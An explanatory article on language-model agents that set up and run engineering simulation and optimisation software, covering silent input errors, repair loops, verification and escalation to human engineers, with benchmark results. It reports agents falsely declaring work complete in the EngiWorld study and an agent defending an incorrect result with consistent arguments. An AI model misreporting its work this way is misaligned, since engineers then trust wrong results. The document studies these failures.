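# Language-model agents that run simulation and optimisation software: how reliable they are and when they should hand over to a human

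## How an agent runs engineering software, and what can go wrong

Engineers use simulation software to predict how a part, a fluid or a factory will behave, and optimisation software to pick a good design or schedule from a very large number of candidates. Both need detailed, exact input, which a trained person normally prepares. In the last few years, researchers have begun to use language models to prepare it instead. An *agent* is a language model in a loop that lets it call software, read the result and decide what to do next. When a user writes a request in ordinary language, the agent sets up the problem, runs the program and reports an answer.

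The programs are mostly old and well tested. The uncertain step is when the agent translates the user's request into input, because a solver will compute an accurate answer to whatever problem it receives, even if it isn't the one the user posed. Most of the experimental evidence on how often this happens, and on when an agent should stop and hand over to a human, dates from 2025 and 2026.

### The agent loop

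A language model only produces text. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the company's documentation for developers, puts it. An ordinary program around the model, the *harness*, does all the running. Suppose a user asks how far a steel bar will bend under a load:

1. The harness sends the model the request, together with a list of tool descriptions. Each description gives a tool's name, its purpose in words and the arguments it needs. A tool that applies a force might need a face of the bar and a number of newtons.
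2. The model replies with a *tool call*, which names one tool and fills in its arguments, for instance `apply_force(face="free_end", newtons=100)`.
3. The harness runs that function and collects whatever comes back, which may be a number, a file or an error message.
4. The harness adds the call and its result to the conversation and sends the whole of it to the model again.
5. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call, or until the harness reaches a limit.

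The closing message can be a follow-up question instead of an answer, as Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent. An agent therefore needs no special mechanism to ask a human, but the model has to initiate it. Turns and tool calls are limited because the conversation grows with every call, which makes long jobs expensive. Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents*, allowed their agents 40 turns and 60 tool calls per task.

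The model receives a tool's description and its results, but never the code behind it. Developers can make the system enforce the input format given in the description, so that a force, for example, is always a number, but the number can still be wrong or the force can be applied to the wrong face of the part.

The model still has to decide which tool to call, in what order, with what arguments, and when to stop. Ajenifujah and colleagues call this orchestration and stress that an agent can get it wrong even when every tool works correctly. For example, an agent can fail to stop. In *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 build simulations of factories. On one task, four attempts used up their whole budget because the agent kept checking whether a long computation had finished.

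### What a solver and an optimiser take in and give back

A *solver* computes a numerical answer to a stated physical or mathematical problem. For solid parts and heat flow the usual approach is the *finite element method*. The program divides the body into small elements, approximates the unknown quantity (displacement, say, or temperature) by a simple function inside each one, and solves for all of them together. The division into elements is the *mesh*. For a part that deforms only slightly, the whole calculation comes down to one matrix equation,

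K u = f

where f holds the loads, u holds the unknown displacements, and the stiffness matrix K depends on the shape, the material, the mesh and the supports. Once the program has u, it derives the stresses inside the part and the reaction forces at the supports.

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a test of language models on the commercial finite element program COMSOL, lists what somebody has to supply to run a simulation: the geometry, the material properties, the physics, the mesh, the solver settings and instructions for extracting the result. The physics includes the *boundary conditions*, which prescribe what happens at the edges of the model, such as a clamped face or a load. If an agent leaves out a boundary condition, a default one applies. In a diffusion problem, the default is that nothing crosses the boundary, as *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*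 (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains for the open-source platform MOOSE. In mechanics, a face without a condition is free to move.

An *optimiser* takes in a *formulation*: the variables it may change, an objective to minimise or maximise, and the constraints an answer must meet. In symbols, it looks for the x that minimises f(x) while every gᵢ(x) ≤ 0. It returns the best x it found, the value of the objective, and a status such as "optimal", "infeasible" (no x meets all the constraints) or "unbounded" (the objective can improve without limit). For many classes of problem, the status "optimal" is backed by a mathematical proof. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent inherits this guarantee only when its formulation is correct.

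### A steel bar, worked by hand

Take a square steel bar, 1 m long and 20 mm on a side, with a stiffness (Young's modulus) E of 200 GPa. A rigid clamp holds one end, and a force P of 100 N pushes down on the other. Textbook beam theory gives the answer without any software. The resistance of the cross-section to bending is I = a⁴/12, where a is the side, which comes to 1.33 × 10⁻⁸ m⁴. The tip then deflects by

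PL³/(3EI) = 12.5 mm

and the stress is highest at the clamp, where the bending moment PL is 100 N·m. There it reaches 6PL/a³ = 75 MPa.

Now let an agent set up the same bar in a finite element program and make one mistake at a time.

| What the agent enters | What the solver does | Tip deflection | Peak stress | Reaction force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bar as the user described it | Converges | 12.5 mm | 75 MPa | 100 N |
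| No clamp | Stops with an error | none | none | none |
| A stiffness of 200 instead of 200,000 MPa | Converges | 12.5 m | 75 MPa | 100 N |
| The 100 N spread along the whole bar | Converges | 4.7 mm | 37.5 MPa | 100 N |

Without the clamp, nothing holds the bar in place, so the matrix equation has no unique solution and a static solver will normally stop and report the problem. An agent can read the error message, add the clamp and run again. This *repair loop* works because the software has located the fault.

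The wrong stiffness comes from a units error. Abaqus' *Units*, a page from the manual of another widely used finite element program, warns that the software has no built-in system of units, so the user has to keep the numbers consistent. An agent working in millimetres and newtons must enter 200,000, but the software will also accept the 200 copied from "200 GPa". Anyone who looks at the deflection will see that 12.5 metres is absurd for a one-metre bar. But a user who asked only about stress would receive the correct 75 MPa from a wrong model, because the stress in this bar doesn't depend on its stiffness.

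Spreading the load is the dangerous mistake. The agent might read "carries 100 N" in the request as 100 N distributed over the bar's length. The deflection is then wL⁴/(8EI) with a load w of 100 N per metre, which gives 4.7 mm, and the moment at the clamp falls by half. The solver converges, the reaction force at the support is exactly 100 N, as it should be, and 4.7 mm is a reasonable deflection for a bar of this size. But the real bar, with the load at its end, will bend 2.7 times as far and carry twice the stress. A mistake that lets the software finish normally and return a plausible but wrong answer is called a *silent error*.

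The size of a mistake can determine what kind of error it becomes. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, give an example from molecular dynamics, where a program moves atoms forward in tiny time steps. Suppose the user requests steps of 2 femtoseconds. If the agent sets 1 femtosecond, the run wastes computing time but gives sound results. At 3 femtoseconds the run finishes with corrupted thermodynamics, and at 10 it crashes. Park and colleagues call both crashes and absurd numbers "loud" errors, and they hold that only inspecting the input script can catch a silent one. That seems too strong, because in the bar example the spread load can be detected by checking the output against a one-line hand calculation from the user's own numbers.

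A similar problem occurs with optimisers. Suppose the user wants the lightest square bar that carries the same tip load with at most 5 mm of deflection and at most 50 MPa of stress. The deflection limit is the binding constraint, and the lightest bar has a side of 25.1 mm and a mass of about 5.0 kg. If the agent omits the deflection limit, the optimiser returns a side of 22.9 mm and a mass of 4.1 kg with the status "optimal", but that bar deflects by 7.3 mm. Dropping a constraint can never make the reported optimum worse, so a formulation that carelessly leaves one out tends to look like a better design.

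### "It ran", "it obeys physics" and "it is what was asked"

These are separate claims about a result, and the bar with the spread load satisfies the first two. The simulation ran, and its result passes a *physics check*, which tests whether a result obeys physical constraints. It passes because the reaction at the clamp balances the load in the input file, in both force and moment. But the user wanted the load at the tip, and only a *fidelity check*, which compares the inputs and outputs with the user's request, can catch that error. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) presents a working system with both kinds of check.

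The weakest claim an agent can make about a simulation is that it ran, and a simulation can run and still be wrong. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) reports on models of mechanical systems written by language models. Averaged over the eight best open-weight language models, 9.9% of tasks failed in the solver, and another 17.1% ran but contained physical or kinematic errors that a user relying on error messages would have missed.

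Song and colleagues found a wider gap in coupled problems, where several kinds of physics interact. They gave 220 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared each resulting MOOSE input with an expert's. Depending on the model, between 41% and 60% of the inputs that ran described a different problem from the one requested, most often because of wrong coefficients or boundary conditions. In a subset that the team solved and could compare, 56 of the 63 inputs that described a different problem missed the reference solution by more than 1%, against 6 of the 48 that passed every check. Newer models did not reliably do better in a related test in which the model also wrote down its own reading of the request. The share of running inputs that described a different problem was 68% for GPT-6 Sol and 30% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

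These figures describe first drafts, which each model wrote in a single call without being able to run them and see the result. The GPT models also had their reasoning setting at "none". An agent in a loop can run its input and see the result. The factory study by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested this approach with discrete-event simulation, which follows parts through a plant from one event to the next. Of 243 attempts, 207 produced a correct model and 6 ran out of budget. The other 30 produced models that built and ran normally but gave wrong answers, so the study's automatic build-and-run test caught none of them.

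In half of those 30, the agent stopped two machines during the operator's break but left the operator on duty, so the simulation counted the break as work. The researchers then wrote eight checks on a model's behaviour, the factory equivalent of physics checks. One of these, that no worker may be busy at a stopped station, flagged all 15 cases without a false alarm. The other seven flagged only one more wrong model, by accident, and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 correct ones. Because the researchers wrote the checks after seeing how agents failed, even these results somewhat overstate how well the checks work.

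Such checks could not catch the other errors because the models were internally consistent. In nine attempts, the prompt said that demand "has doubled" and the starting model already included the increase, but the agent doubled demand again. In two others, the agent found the right arrangement of buffers but reported a throughput 60 times too low because it read minutes as hours. A plant manager would see that this number was absurd, but the software had no expected value to compare it with.

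A fidelity check compares a simulation with an expectation drawn from the request, so it depends on reading the request correctly. Mudur and colleagues had a second language model make a back-of-the-envelope estimate of the answer from the problem description before the simulation ran. Song and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the equations from a MOOSE input and compares them with a written specification. The comparison helped models repair their inputs when an expert had written the specification. Results were mixed when the model had extracted the specification from the request, and several models changed correct inputs to match their own misreading. For example, if an agent misreads the direction of a load, a check based on that reading will not catch the error.

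### Verification and validation

Engineers had terms for judging whether to trust a simulation long before language models wrote any. *Verification* means checking that the program solved the equations correctly, and *validation* means checking that those were the right equations for the real object. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019, reaffirmed in 2025) was written to give the field a common language for both.

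ASME's definitions, reproduced in SimTK's *Verification*, divide verification into two parts. Code verification checks the software for mistakes, for example by testing whether it returns the textbook value for a tip-loaded beam. Calculation verification estimates how accurate a particular run is. The second matters more for agents, since they choose the mesh and the elements, and a poor choice can give a wrong result without any warning. Abaqus' *Full integration* reports a test on a slender clamped beam whose tip should move by 3.09 mm. Although all the inputs described the right beam and load, the simplest solid elements gave under 8% of that deflection on a coarse mesh and only 56% on the finest mesh tested. More elaborate elements came within 1% even on the coarse mesh.

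Validation requires a physical test, such as hanging a weight of about 10 kg from the end of an actual bar and measuring how far the end moves. If it drops 14 mm, the clamp may be giving a little. In that case the model was wrong to assume a perfectly rigid clamp, and refining the mesh would not have corrected the error.

The spread load can pass both verification and validation. Verification succeeds because 4.7 mm is the correct solution to the equations in the input. A physical test would reveal the mistake only if the person running it loaded the bar as the user meant, rather than as the input file specifies. Song and colleagues point out that verification and validation both rely on the input matching what its author intended. That was a fair assumption when the person with the question wrote the input or talked to whoever did. When an agent writes the input, that assumption needs a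 separate check.

Papers on agents use these words loosely. When Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira call a model valid, they mean it behaves like a reference model written by a person, and they leave validation against the real plant to the human modeller. Reference models can also be wrong. In the same study, an agent rebuilt a published model of a robotised welding workshop, and differences between the two models revealed an error in the experts' version.

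### Three reasons to turn to a human

The simplest reason for an agent to stop is that it lacks a fact it can't look up. It can look up the stiffness of steel, but not where a customer intends to hang a load. If the request doesn't include this, the agent should ask the person who knows, which is called a *clarification*. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, Claude Opus models are much more likely to notice that a tool call lacks a required value and to ask for it, whereas Claude Sonnet models may fill in a reasonable guess. In the page's example, a user asks for the weather without naming a place, and a model might look up New York. Guessing a city does little harm, but in the factory study, none of the nine attempts that doubled the demand twice began with a question about what "has doubled" meant.

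An agent may also have all the facts and still doubt its answer, for example when two meshes give different results or the solver's deflection is far from the hand estimate, and further runs don't settle it. *Escalation*, the decision to stop and pass the problem to a human, then makes sense whenever the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds the cost of the human's time. This works only if the agent's doubt matches its actual chance of error, a property called *calibration*. Silent errors make calibration harder because nothing in the run looks wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of physics simulations made with a language model's help, describes a worse problem, in which an agent defends an incorrect result with sophisticated and consistent arguments, and further questioning only leads it to elaborate them. An independent estimate is a better test of a result than asking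 the model whether it is sure.

The last reason to hand over is that the agent has no authority to make the decision. Common structural steel begins to deform permanently at about 250 MPa, so the bar at 75 MPa has a safety factor of a little over three. An agent can calculate that, but the engineer responsible for the bar should decide whether three is enough when it hangs over a walkway. A more accurate agent would have less reason to doubt its answers, but it would still have no authority to approve the bar. Developers already write limits of this sort into their systems. Bolin reports that the instructions Codex sends to its model include rules on when to ask the user's permission before running a command. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira leave the question and the decision to the human modeller, while the agent builds the model, tests it and reports its assumptions.

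## Building a finite element model in COMSOL, Abaqus and Ansys

Engineers usually operate commercial finite element packages such as COMSOL, Abaqus and Ansys through windows and menus. Each package can also run scripts of commands, and most agents use these scripts. The steel bar needed only a few choices, but even a simple model in one of these packages takes dozens of commands, each of which must use the package's own names.

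The main part of FEABench, the COMSOL test by Mudur and colleagues, has 15 problems adapted from COMSOL's public tutorials. Each problem has a single target number, and the team ran a reference script for each one to confirm that it produces that number.

### From a written problem to a temperature

One of the 15 problems concerns heat flow through the wall of a thick hollow cylinder, 14 cm tall, with an inner radius of 2 cm and an outer radius of 10 cm. Heat enters at 500,000 watts per square metre through a band of the inner surface, and the rest of that surface lets no heat through. The top, the bottom and the outer surface stay at 273.15 K, the freezing point of water. The user wants the temperature at one point inside the wall. To get it, the agent has to write commands for five stages:

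1. **Geometry.** The cylinder looks the same from every side, so a flat slice through the wall is enough. The agent has to work out that this slice is a rectangle, 8 cm wide and 14 cm high, which starts 2 cm from the axis. Two extra points on its inner edge, at heights of 4 cm and 10 cm, mark off the heated band.
2. **Material.** The wall has a thermal conductivity of 52 W/(m·K).
3. **Physics and boundary conditions.** The agent creates a heat-transfer "interface", COMSOL's name for a ready-made set of equations. It then adds a fixed temperature on three edges and a heat flux on the heated band. The remaining pieces of the inner edge need no command, because insulation is the default.
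4. **Mesh and solution.** The default mesh and solver settings are good enough here.
5. **Extraction.** The agent defines a point at a radius of 4 cm and a height of 4 cm, evaluates the temperature there and exports it to a text file. The right answer is 333 K.

A person would select the edges by clicking on them. The agents in this test couldn't see COMSOL's window, so the benchmark gives them edge numbers. The fixed temperature belongs on edges 2, 5 and 6, and the heat on edge 3. These numbers are correct only if the agent builds the geometry much as the reference script does. If it leaves out the two extra points, COMSOL numbers the edges differently and edge 3 is no longer the heated band.

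Even this hand-checked problem contains errors. Mudur and colleagues' description puts the heated band between 0.04 m and 1 m, but the cylinder is only 0.14 m tall, and their step-by-step version ends the band at 0.10 m. The description also places the target point on the inner surface, although the point's radius is twice that of the surface. The problem can be solved by hand as a mathematical series, which gives 333 K for a band that ends at 0.10 m. If the band runs to the top of the cylinder, the answer is about 340 K, and if the point lies on the inner surface, it is about 396 K. FEABench accepts any answer within 10% of the target value, so it would accept 340 K but not 396 K.

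The 10% tolerance is also looser than it looks, because it applies to a temperature in kelvins. Ten percent of 333 K is 33 K, but the heating raises the point only 60 K above its surroundings. An agent that calculated a rise of 27 K, less than half the true rise, would still pass.

### Scripts that run and answers that are right

Few of the models tested in 2025 got as far as a final number, so Mudur and colleagues also scored partial progress. *Executability* is the share of a script's lines that COMSOL accepts without an error. The *model tree score* compares what the script built with what the reference script built. COMSOL stores a model as a tree, with branches for geometry, physics, solver and so on, and the score is

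(S(agent, reference) − S(empty, reference)) / (1 − S(empty, reference))

where S is the textual similarity of two trees, from 0 to 1. An untouched model therefore scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. For the final number, a language model first judges whether the exported value is a genuine result of the right kind, which makes it a "valid target". Only then does the 10% test apply.

| Model and method | Executability | Model tree score | Valid targets |
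|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one prompt | 0.79 | 0.69 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one prompt | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0 of 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a list of COMSOL's physics names | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro as an agent | 0.88 | 0.56 | 2 of 15 |

The agent got 88% of its lines to run and came within 10% of the target on one problem. Even that answer was wrong, because the agent had exported COMSOL's default temperature of 20 °C and the correct answer was 18.3 °C. The language-model judge was instructed to reject 20 °C as a default but accepted this answer, perhaps because the exported figure was 19.999.

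The agent writes 20 draft scripts, then corrects the best of them over 20 rounds. In each round, COMSOL runs the script and returns a message for every line. One model proposes a corrected script, and another looks up valid names and properties or searches a library of 768 annotated code snippets. When more than 90% of the lines run, another model compares the script with the problem description to catch errors that COMSOL doesn't report, such as a wrong unit.

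Correction raised executability from 0.62 to 0.88 but barely changed the model tree score. The repair loop fixed the lines that produced error messages without bringing the model much closer to the reference model. At 88% executability, a 50-line script still has six lines that fail, and a single missing heat source or export command is enough to make the answer wrong or missing.

Much of the trouble came from using the wrong names. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better overall when the prompt spelled out every step, partly because it copied menu labels from the instructions into its code, such as "Heat Transfer in Solids" where the command requires `HeatTransfer`. When the prompt included one worked example, only 54% of the physics interfaces it created existed in COMSOL, and a list of valid names raised this to 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet created 80% of the physics features in the reference scripts,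 such as a fixed temperature on an edge, but reproduced only 22% of the settings within them. Some of those misses may be harmless, since different scripts can build the same model.

### Newer scores

All of these models date from 2024. Shi and Zhang (2026) gave the 15 problems to general coding agents in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, solved 5 each in a single run. Shi and Zhang say the original specialised system also solved 5, but by Mudur and colleagues' account, their COMSOL agent had only one answer within the tolerance, and that answer was the default temperature. The newer agents therefore probably did better than the original system, rather than just matching it.

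Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *MarkovSim*, had an agent use Abaqus to solve two of the 15 FEABench problems, a tapered beam bending under its own weight and a vibrating deep beam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got both right in all three runs. Two problems are weak evidence about the other 13, and the agent had help from a reviewer. But the study shows what a more careful building process looks like, and where errors still get through.

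MarkovSim first agrees a specification and a plan with an engineer, then builds the model one step at a time on a temporary copy. After each step, the agent checks that the script ran, reads back properties such as the number of elements, and looks at a rendered picture to see, for example, which way a load points. The step is added to the model only if these checks pass. This is slow, with even the shortest problem taking more than 500 model calls per run.

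The agent attempted six problems three times each, and 16 of the 18 runs passed. It made 134 repairs, of which 117 fixed a fault within the step that caused it. Eight faults got into the accepted finite element model, and the other 17 repairs corrected them. The reviewing engineer was another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which did not know the right answers. In 134 reviews it asked for 27 corrections, all about what the finite element model should represent, such as the direction of a load, and none about Abaqus commands. Commands had been the main obstacle for the older language models in FEABench.

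One of the two failures began with units that didn't match between steps. The agent noticed the mismatch only when it extracted the result, and it damaged the model when it tried to fix the problem. In the other, a stress had the right magnitude but the wrong sign, so tension appeared as compression. This error passed the agent's own checks and the review, and a hand estimate of the magnitude would have missed it too.

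### Abaqus scripts that never submit the job

*VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) classifies language models' failures in writing Abaqus scripts. In 45% of failures, the script defined the whole model but never submitted it as a job, or didn't wait for the job to finish, so the solver never ran and there was no result file. Another 30% came from commands that don't exist, such as `mesh.EdgeArray`, because the language model had confused which object a command belongs to. In the remaining 25%, the script tried to start afresh by deleting `Model-1`, a container that Abaqus often protects, and the program crashed.

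These percentages come from the error logs of one experiment. Zhang and colleagues do not give the total number of failures, and the percentages are consistent with as few as 20. They also seem at odds with the team's scores for script writing, where GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen 3 Max got full marks for submitting the job and Gemini 3 Pro was the only one of the four general models to lose any. The 45% is therefore weak evidence of how often this mistake happens, though the mistake is easy to recognise.

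A count from error logs also leaves out silent errors, which may well have been more common. The same four models scored between 0.30 and 0.39 out of 1 on a separate measure of the loads in the script.

VFEAgent, the team's own system, catches some of the listed failures before Abaqus starts. An ordinary program scans the script for a missing job submission or a forbidden deletion, and the model rewrites the script if the scan finds either. If the run still fails, a debugging agent receives the error log and notes on similar past failures. In one example, the log showed a crash at the line that deleted `Model-1`. The agent read in the notes that this deletion is not allowed in Abaqus and added code to handle the error. After three failed retries, the system would switch to a fixed template, but this never happened in the tests.

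All of VFEAgent's scripts ran, and they scored 1.00 for both loads and boundary conditions. But the system starts from an engineering drawing, and the stage that reads the drawing scored only 0.60 at detecting boundary conditions. If that stage misses a support, a script that follows its output exactly will omit the support too.

### How much repair helps

*CAX-Agent* (Lin, Hai and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of repairing scripts that its system writes in APDL, the command language of Ansys. The system is designed to apply fixed rules first, then have a language model rewrite the script, then give the model more context, and finally hand over to a human. The experiment tested the first two kinds of repair separately against no repair, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model. It used 50 simple tasks (35 on static loads, 10 on vibration and 5 on heat). Each task ran three times under each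 of the three settings, for a total of 450 runs.

| Repair after a failure | Attempts allowed | Runs completed | Human score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69.3% | 2.74 |
| Four fixed rules | 2 | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| Model reads the error log and rewrites the script | 4 | 92.7% | 3.59 |

A run counts as completed if Ansys produces at least one picture of a result, whatever the picture shows. The human scores are more informative. Two raters judged the pictures without knowing which setting had produced them, and both ranked the settings in this order. The difference in their scores between fixed rules and no repair could be due to chance. Rewriting by the model scored clearly higher, but the model had twice as many attempts as the rules, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from reading the error log and how much from trying again.

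Some of the fixed rules could also turn a visible failure into a silent error. If meshing fails, one rule doubles the element size. This may let the run finish, but the coarser mesh can give a badly wrong result, as it did in Abaqus' own beam test. If results are missing, another rule reads the last available load step, even though the solver may have stopped before applying the full load. An agent that makes such a repair should report it with the answer, because the user would otherwise assume that the original settings still applied.

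Three tasks still failed in most of their runs when the model did the rewriting. Lin and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to thin walls and other shapes that are hard to mesh. They did not test how well the system hands such cases to a human.

*A Multi-AI-agent Framework Enabling End-to-end Finite Element Analysis...* (Sarker and colleagues, 2026) describes AbaqusAgent, in which separate agents interpret the request, plan the model, write the input, run it, review it and draw the results. The system succeeded on 86% of 50 solid mechanics problems. This figure can't be compared directly with the 92.7% for Ansys, because the two teams used different problems and a picture on the screen is an unusually easy standard to meet.

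### Writing the method instead of operating a package

An agent could write code for the finite element method or another numerical method in a general language such as Python, instead of using a commercial package. Zhang and colleagues treat these as separate skills. They name FEABench as a test of using a commercial package and FEM-Bench, another benchmark from 2025, as a test of the underlying mathematics.

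Mudur and colleagues also gave their 15 problems to SWE-agent, a software engineering agent, to solve in Python without COMSOL. It produced a valid number for 11 problems and came within 10% on 4, which was far better than the COMSOL agent managed. This isn't surprising, since language models have seen much more Python than COMSOL code. SWE-agent no longer had difficulty getting code to run, but its answers lacked precision because it had to write out every equation and numerical scheme that COMSOL supplies ready-made.

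Home-made solvers also make a wrong answer harder to trace. COMSOL's equations have been tested for years, so an engineer who doubts a result can concentrate on the input. When the agent has written the solver, somebody has to verify that code as well.

ALL-FEM, a 2026 system, writes code for FEniCS, an open-source library that assembles and solves equations the user states. It combines nine agents with language models trained further on FEniCS code, and its developers have released reference solutions for 31 problems. Shi and Zhang left it out of their main comparison because they couldn't tell from the released material how the developers had scored runs. Lei and colleagues cite the ALL-FEM work when warning about long repair loops. As failed attempts fill up the conversation, the language model loses track of the user's constraints and may change the simulation's parameters arbitrarily.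 A run that succeeds after many repairs may therefore no longer describe the original problem.

### Tutorial problems and industrial parts

Most of these test sets are small. If an agent solves 5 of 15 problems, its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 62%. The problems are also easier than ordinary engineering work. Mudur and colleagues used only tutorials that were under 20 pages, required no imported geometry and took no more than a minute to solve. The Ansys tasks use regular shapes, small deformations and one kind of physics at a time. Many of the problems and their answers are public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

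Few studies in this literature simulate industrial shapes. *FeaGPT* (Qi and Xu, 2025) is an exception. Its system used the open-source solver CalculiX to simulate a turbocharger's seven-blade compressor and twelve-blade turbine at 110,000 revolutions per minute. Qi and Xu describe the results as physically realistic, which is a weaker standard than agreement with a measurement or an expert's model. Two parts are also too few to estimate a success rate.

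Scores are lower on a broader test, *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,301 tasks in 26 engineering programs, including Abaqus and Ansys. Gao, Qu and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of these tasks. Automated checks inspect the files the agent delivers, and most tasks count as solved only if every requirement is met. Claude Opus 5 scored highest across all kinds of engineering software, with 44.7 points out of 100. It also led on the simulation tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 29.2.

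The two strongest models usually failed by declaring the work complete when it was not (87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 74% of Claude Opus 5's), and seldom by running out of turns. Across the seven models, most false declarations of completion involved wrong geometry or data that no longer matched between stages of the work. Gao and colleagues describe a run in which the agent entered a load as a pressure when the task called for a force. Abaqus accepts either, and a pressure of 100 on a face of 400 square millimetres pushes 400 times as hard as a force of 100.

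## Repairing fluid simulations from solver error messages in OpenFOAM

Computational fluid dynamics predicts how a liquid or gas moves by computing quantities such as velocity and pressure in each cell of a mesh. OpenFOAM is a free, open-source package for this. *SwarmFoam* (2026) points out that OpenFOAM suits agents because text files control every stage of a simulation, so an agent doesn't have to operate windows or menus.

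### Why a first attempt often fails

An OpenFOAM simulation is a folder, called a *case*. Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Foam-Agent*, describe its main parts:

- `system` holds the run time, the time step and the numerical methods.
- `constant` holds the properties of the fluid and the turbulence model.
- `0` holds the starting values and boundary conditions for each quantity.
- `Allrun` is a script that lists the commands to run, in order.

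*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical OpenFOAM case has six or seven configuration files and 300 to 600 lines. The files depend on one another, so one wrong name can stop the run. If the mesh has a surface named `inlet`, for example, every file in the `0` directory must give a condition for `inlet`. A different turbulence model may also need different files. When Somasekharan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write whole cases from a single prompt, without examples or a second attempt, only about 6% ran.

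OpenFOAM's error messages are often precise enough for an agent to act on. *A Preliminary Assessment of Coding Agents for CFD Workflows* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that failed at launch with the message "Unknown mixture type perfectGas". The log listed `pureMixture` as the supported option, so the agent switched to it and the solver started. But a case that starts can still become unstable later. With its standard instructions, the agent, using MiniMax-M2.1, got only 4 of 9 cases to the required end time.

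### Planner, writer, runner and reviewer

The specialised systems of 2024 and 2025 divide the work among several agents. *MetaOpenFOAM* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern with four roles. An architect analyses the request and finds a similar example among OpenFOAM's tutorials, an input writer produces the files, a runner executes them, and a reviewer diagnoses errors and suggests changes. ChatCFD divides the work similarly and has a knowledge base drawn from the literature. MCP-SIM uses the same approach with the finite element library FEniCS and has six GPT-4o agents, one of which clarifies the user's request.

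Foam-Agent has six roles and four search indexes, which separately cover case structure, file contents, scripts and command documentation. It writes the files in order of dependency and shows the model the earlier files when it writes a later one. The repair loop then works as follows:

1. The runner executes the case and extracts the errors from the log.
2. The reviewer looks for the smallest change that would remove those errors without breaking the user's constraints.
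3. The system applies the change and records it, so that the reviewer doesn't go round in circles.
4. The loop ends when the case runs or when it reaches its limit, at which point it returns "FAILURE".

*Foam-Agent 2.0* (Yue, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) tested the design with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 110 cases. Foam-Agent got 88.2% of them to run, compared with 55.5% for MetaOpenFOAM. Without the reviewer's repair loop, Foam-Agent's success rate fell to 56.4%. The agent was allowed up to ten loops per case but averaged 0.79. The loop also reduced the effect of weaker retrieval. Replacing the four retrieval indexes with one lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points without the reviewer, but by less than 4 with it.

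### A single general coding agent

Shi and Zhang asked how much of this machinery a modern coding agent still needs. In mid-2026 they tested Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.5, CodeWhale with DeepSeek V4, and opencode with Qwen3.5-Plus. Each agent worked alone, with no separate planner, reviewer or specialised search index. It edited files, ran commands and saw the output.

| Benchmark (cases) | Specialised system, as published | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
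|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoamBench (110) | 97 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 85 |
| MetaOpenFOAM v1 (8) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| MetaOpenFOAM v2 (13) | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| NL2FOAM (21) | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 18 |
| MCP-SIM (12) | 11 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

FoamBench is the OpenFOAM part of CFDLLMBench, and NL2FOAM comes from a system whose model had extra training on OpenFOAM files. On FoamBench, the best general agent scored 96.4% and Foam-Agent scored 88.2%. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of one or two cases on the small benchmarks mean little.

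Shi and Zhang then varied three factors, using Claude Opus 4.6, and the tutorials had the largest effect. The agent solved 80.9% of FoamBench without tutorials, 92.7% when reading them was optional, and 96.4% when it had to read the relevant one first. On 45 mechanical simulations in another program, PyChrono, required reading raised the score only from 22 to 25, and on MCP-SIM the agent solved all 12 tasks either way.

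FoamBench probably exaggerates the value of tutorials, because its 110 cases are variations on 11 of them, and an agent that finds the right one already has most of the answer. Xiao and colleagues found that, on nine tasks close to a tutorial, an instruction to start from the nearest one raised completed runs from 4 to 9. On four tasks that needed a new mesh around an obstacle, MiniMax-M2.1 still made errors when given the same instruction. Two of its meshes left out the obstacle, and a third kept the tutorial's cylinder without moving it to the requested position. Such errors trigger no error message, because a solver can compute the flow even through an empty channel. GPT-5.2 completed all four tasks with or without the instruction.

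The second experiment added an instruction to criticise the case files before running the solver. The score stayed at 106 of 110. This is limited evidence against self-criticism, because only four cases were left to fix. The standard prompt already required the agent to compare its plan with the tutorial, item by item, and to check that the files agreed with one another, so the experiment shows only that a further round of self-criticism did not raise the score.

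The third experiment limited how many times the agent could run an OpenFOAM program. Reading and editing files did not count.

| Limit on OpenFOAM calls | Cases solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 79 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 85 | 77.3% |
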